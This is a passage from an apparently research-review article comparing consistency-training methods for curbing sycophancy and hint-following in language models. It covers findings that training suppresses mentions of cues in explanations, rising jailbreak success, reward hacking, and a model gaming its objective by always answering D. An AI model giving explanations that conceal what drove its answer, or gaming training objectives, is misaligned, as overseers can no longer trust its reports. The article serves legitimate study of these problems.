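| Mentions, trained cue | Fell with BCT only | Fell with both |
| Mentions, average of other cues | Fell with BCT only | Fell with BCT, rose with RMCT |

BCT did not reduce GPT OSS 20B's average number of switches on other cues, mainly because the model became more likely to stick to a planted earlier answer, the only cue spread over several turns of conversation.

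The control runs compared the clean question with itself. The BCT control mentioned cues about as often as the original model, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop in mentions. When Imran and colleagues trained on two cues instead of one, mentions fell somewhat with RMCT too, but much less than with BCT. Accuracy on clean questions stayed between 10% and 18% throughout, with no clear differences between methods.

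Some switches happen by chance. If a model picks the hinted option 20% of the time whether or not the hint is there, 16% of questions (0.2 × 0.8) will still count as switches. The cue had no effect on those answers, so a response that doesn't mention it isn't hiding anything. But chance is unlikely to explain the result, because it would produce as many switches away from the hinted answer as towards it, and switches away were much rarer. On Llama, the two methods also reduced switches on the other cues equally, but only BCT reduced mentions.

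The earlier data from Chua and colleagues are less clear. For suggested answers, GPT-3.5 mentioned the cue in 4% of the cue-following responses they checked before BCT and in none after. For arguments, the rate went from 4% to 6%. Mentions were already so rare before BCT that it could not have reduced them by much.

RMCT used only 64 training questions, while BCT used 2,048. But RMCT needed 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total, so it took much more computation.

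#### Training on the model's current responses

RMCT generates new responses throughout training, whereas BCT records them once at the start. Generating new responses doesn't by itself protect mentions of the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model answer the cued question during training and compare each word's probability with the probability that the original model gives it on the clean question. The penalty for a word is

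**log p(word | x′) − log p₀(word | x)**

where p₀ comes from the original model. Suppose the model starts its response with "You" 20% of the time when the user has suggested an answer, but the original model would do so only 0.1% of the time on the clean question. The penalty for that word is log 200, or 5.3, so the method should discourage mentions of the hint much as BCT does. The paper's sycophancy measures cover only the final answer.

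The method did better than BCT on those measures. Averaged over three models, the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method. BCT also reduced general ability, including a 28-point drop on a mathematics test, and the new method largely avoided such losses. The jailbreak comparison is harder to use because, according to the abstract, the BCT model resisted 87% of attacks, while according to the introduction, 87% of attacks succeeded.

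### Making a bad habit more consistent

Every method so far assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues removed training examples where it did not. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have a specific fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training to test what happens when the assumption fails.

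The table covers ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination. It gives the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent and the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | ACT, runs improved | ACT, change | BCT, runs improved | BCT, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| Broad harmful behaviour learned from narrow examples | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
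| Relying on a misleading word in reviews | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT also made it worse on average, but 35% of its runs improved, so the result could be due to chance. Neither method reliably changed the third fault, which is the closest to the shortcuts in the classifier experiments because the models had learned to link words such as "ambiance" with a particular rating.

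Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. The models exploited scoring flaws in many ways, but their sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Africa and Mani say their results differ from Irpan and colleagues' because their own models often misbehaved even on clean prompts. However, their printed example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and includes no guess from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. The sycophancy may instead have carried over in the style of the response.

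The risk seems smaller for finished chat models. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed it in the versions with standard chat training. However, on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

The RMCT formula has the same weakness. Suppose the chosen behaviour is praising poor work, and the model praises it 60% of the time on the reference prompt and 40% of the time on the other. The reward for praise is then −(0.4 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.4) = +0.12, so training would increase the praise.

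Fixing one fault can also worsen another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) used BCT to stop Gemma 3 27B from expressing frustration when users repeatedly rejected its work. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping, even when it should have refused.

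### Ignoring correct hints too

Users sometimes give good hints. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested whether models still follow such hints after training. The study is the first to compare BCT, ACT, RMCT and an attention-based method on the same data. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer with a single letter, always placing a suggested answer before the question.

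All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced how often the models followed correct suggestions by about as much. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two drops differed by at most seven percentage points.

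This happened because ignoring every hint satisfies all the training objectives, and 80% of the training hints were wrong. Even when the hint was correct, BCT often trained the model to reject it, because the target was the model's own answer without the hint. For Gemma, that answer disagreed with the correct hint in 144 of 239 cases. Using correct answers to choose BCT's targets didn't help, because the model then also resisted wrong hints less.

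The training was also less effective when the hint was moved. Gupta and colleagues compared hints that had been about equally persuasive and found that ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect of wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the effect of those placed after them. Training BCT with hints in several positions made it work on hints at the end of the prompt too, but on Llama this halved the benefit for hints at the start.

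RMCT on Gemma produced a version of the constant solution, with the trained model answering D on 54% of clean questions. A model that always answered D would resist every hint towards A, B or C, and its answers would match with and without the hint. After a correction for this preference, Gemma trained with RMCT resisted new kinds of cue about as well as Gemma trained with BCT, though RMCT kept a clear lead on Llama. Imran and colleagues describe an additional reward that might prevent the preference for D by keeping the model's behaviour on clean questions close to where it started, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

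Gupta and colleagues also examined how the remaining errors arose. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, that carry cues to the answer. Replacing these heads' activity with their activity on the clean prompt corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for randomly chosen heads. The training had therefore reduced the cue's influence without removing the pathway that carries it. Because these models gave no reasoning, the study doesn't show whether they would have mentioned the cues.

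### How the methods compare with classifier penalties

| Method | What must match with and without the cue | What can differ | Closest classifier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Every word of the response | Internal processing | Output consistency, if the explanation counts as output |
| ACT | Activations at the end of the prompt | The response, except through those activations | None |
| Attention Consistency Training | Attention over the shared words | Other activations and the response | Attention consistency |
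| RMCT | How often a chosen answer occurs | The reasoning | Output consistency for the label |

Attention Consistency Training, which Gautam and colleagues introduced, is the closest match to a classifier penalty. It compares attention weights with and without the cue, as Han, Tu and Li did for edited biographies, but it does so in every layer. A model therefore can't satisfy it by adjusting only the top layer, as the classifiers of Ferreira and colleagues could. Averaged over five models, it cut the effect of cues on a sycophancy test to about 2% of its original size, but in Gupta and colleagues' experiment it removed only about half of the effect on Gemma, so the result depends heavily on the setting.

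Most classifier penalties compare two explanations that can both change during training, so both can become less informative. BCT and ACT instead use a fixed target from the original model, which prevents this as long as the original behaviour was good. RMCT's target changes during training, so a model could satisfy RMCT by preferring D.

A synonym swap also differs from a hint because it leaves the evidence in place, so the same explanation can be right before and after the edit. A hint adds a new possible cause of the answer. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation has to mention it, and so has to differ from the explanation given without the hint. Rewarding identical explanations in that case is a mistake, just as it is a mistake to penalise a rationale for changing after an edit has removed evidence such as the word "superb".

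Learning to ignore hints also doesn't make a model stable when someone rephrases the question. Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten paraphrases of each question and measured how much its answers varied, with 0 bits meaning the same answer every time. The variation was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits for both BCT and the control.

The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) treats sycophancy and the faithfulness of reasoning as cases of one general consistency objective. Chua and colleagues likewise argue that more consistent reasoning is more faithful, because it helps people predict what the model will do. The loss of cue mentions after training complicates this argument. Suppose a hint changes 40 of 100 answers before BCT, and the model mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 explanations. After BCT, the hint changes only 10 answers, but the model never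 mentions it. Misleading explanations fall from 30 to 10, but someone who reads the explanations to catch answers that depend on the hint would catch a quarter of them before training and none afterward.

A different reward could encourage the model to disclose the hint. *Self-CTRL* rewards a model when its explanation correctly predicts its behaviour, which should favour "I followed your suggestion" over an invented reason about the Sun. Imran and colleagues propose adding a reward to RMCT for mentioning a cue, but they have not tested it.
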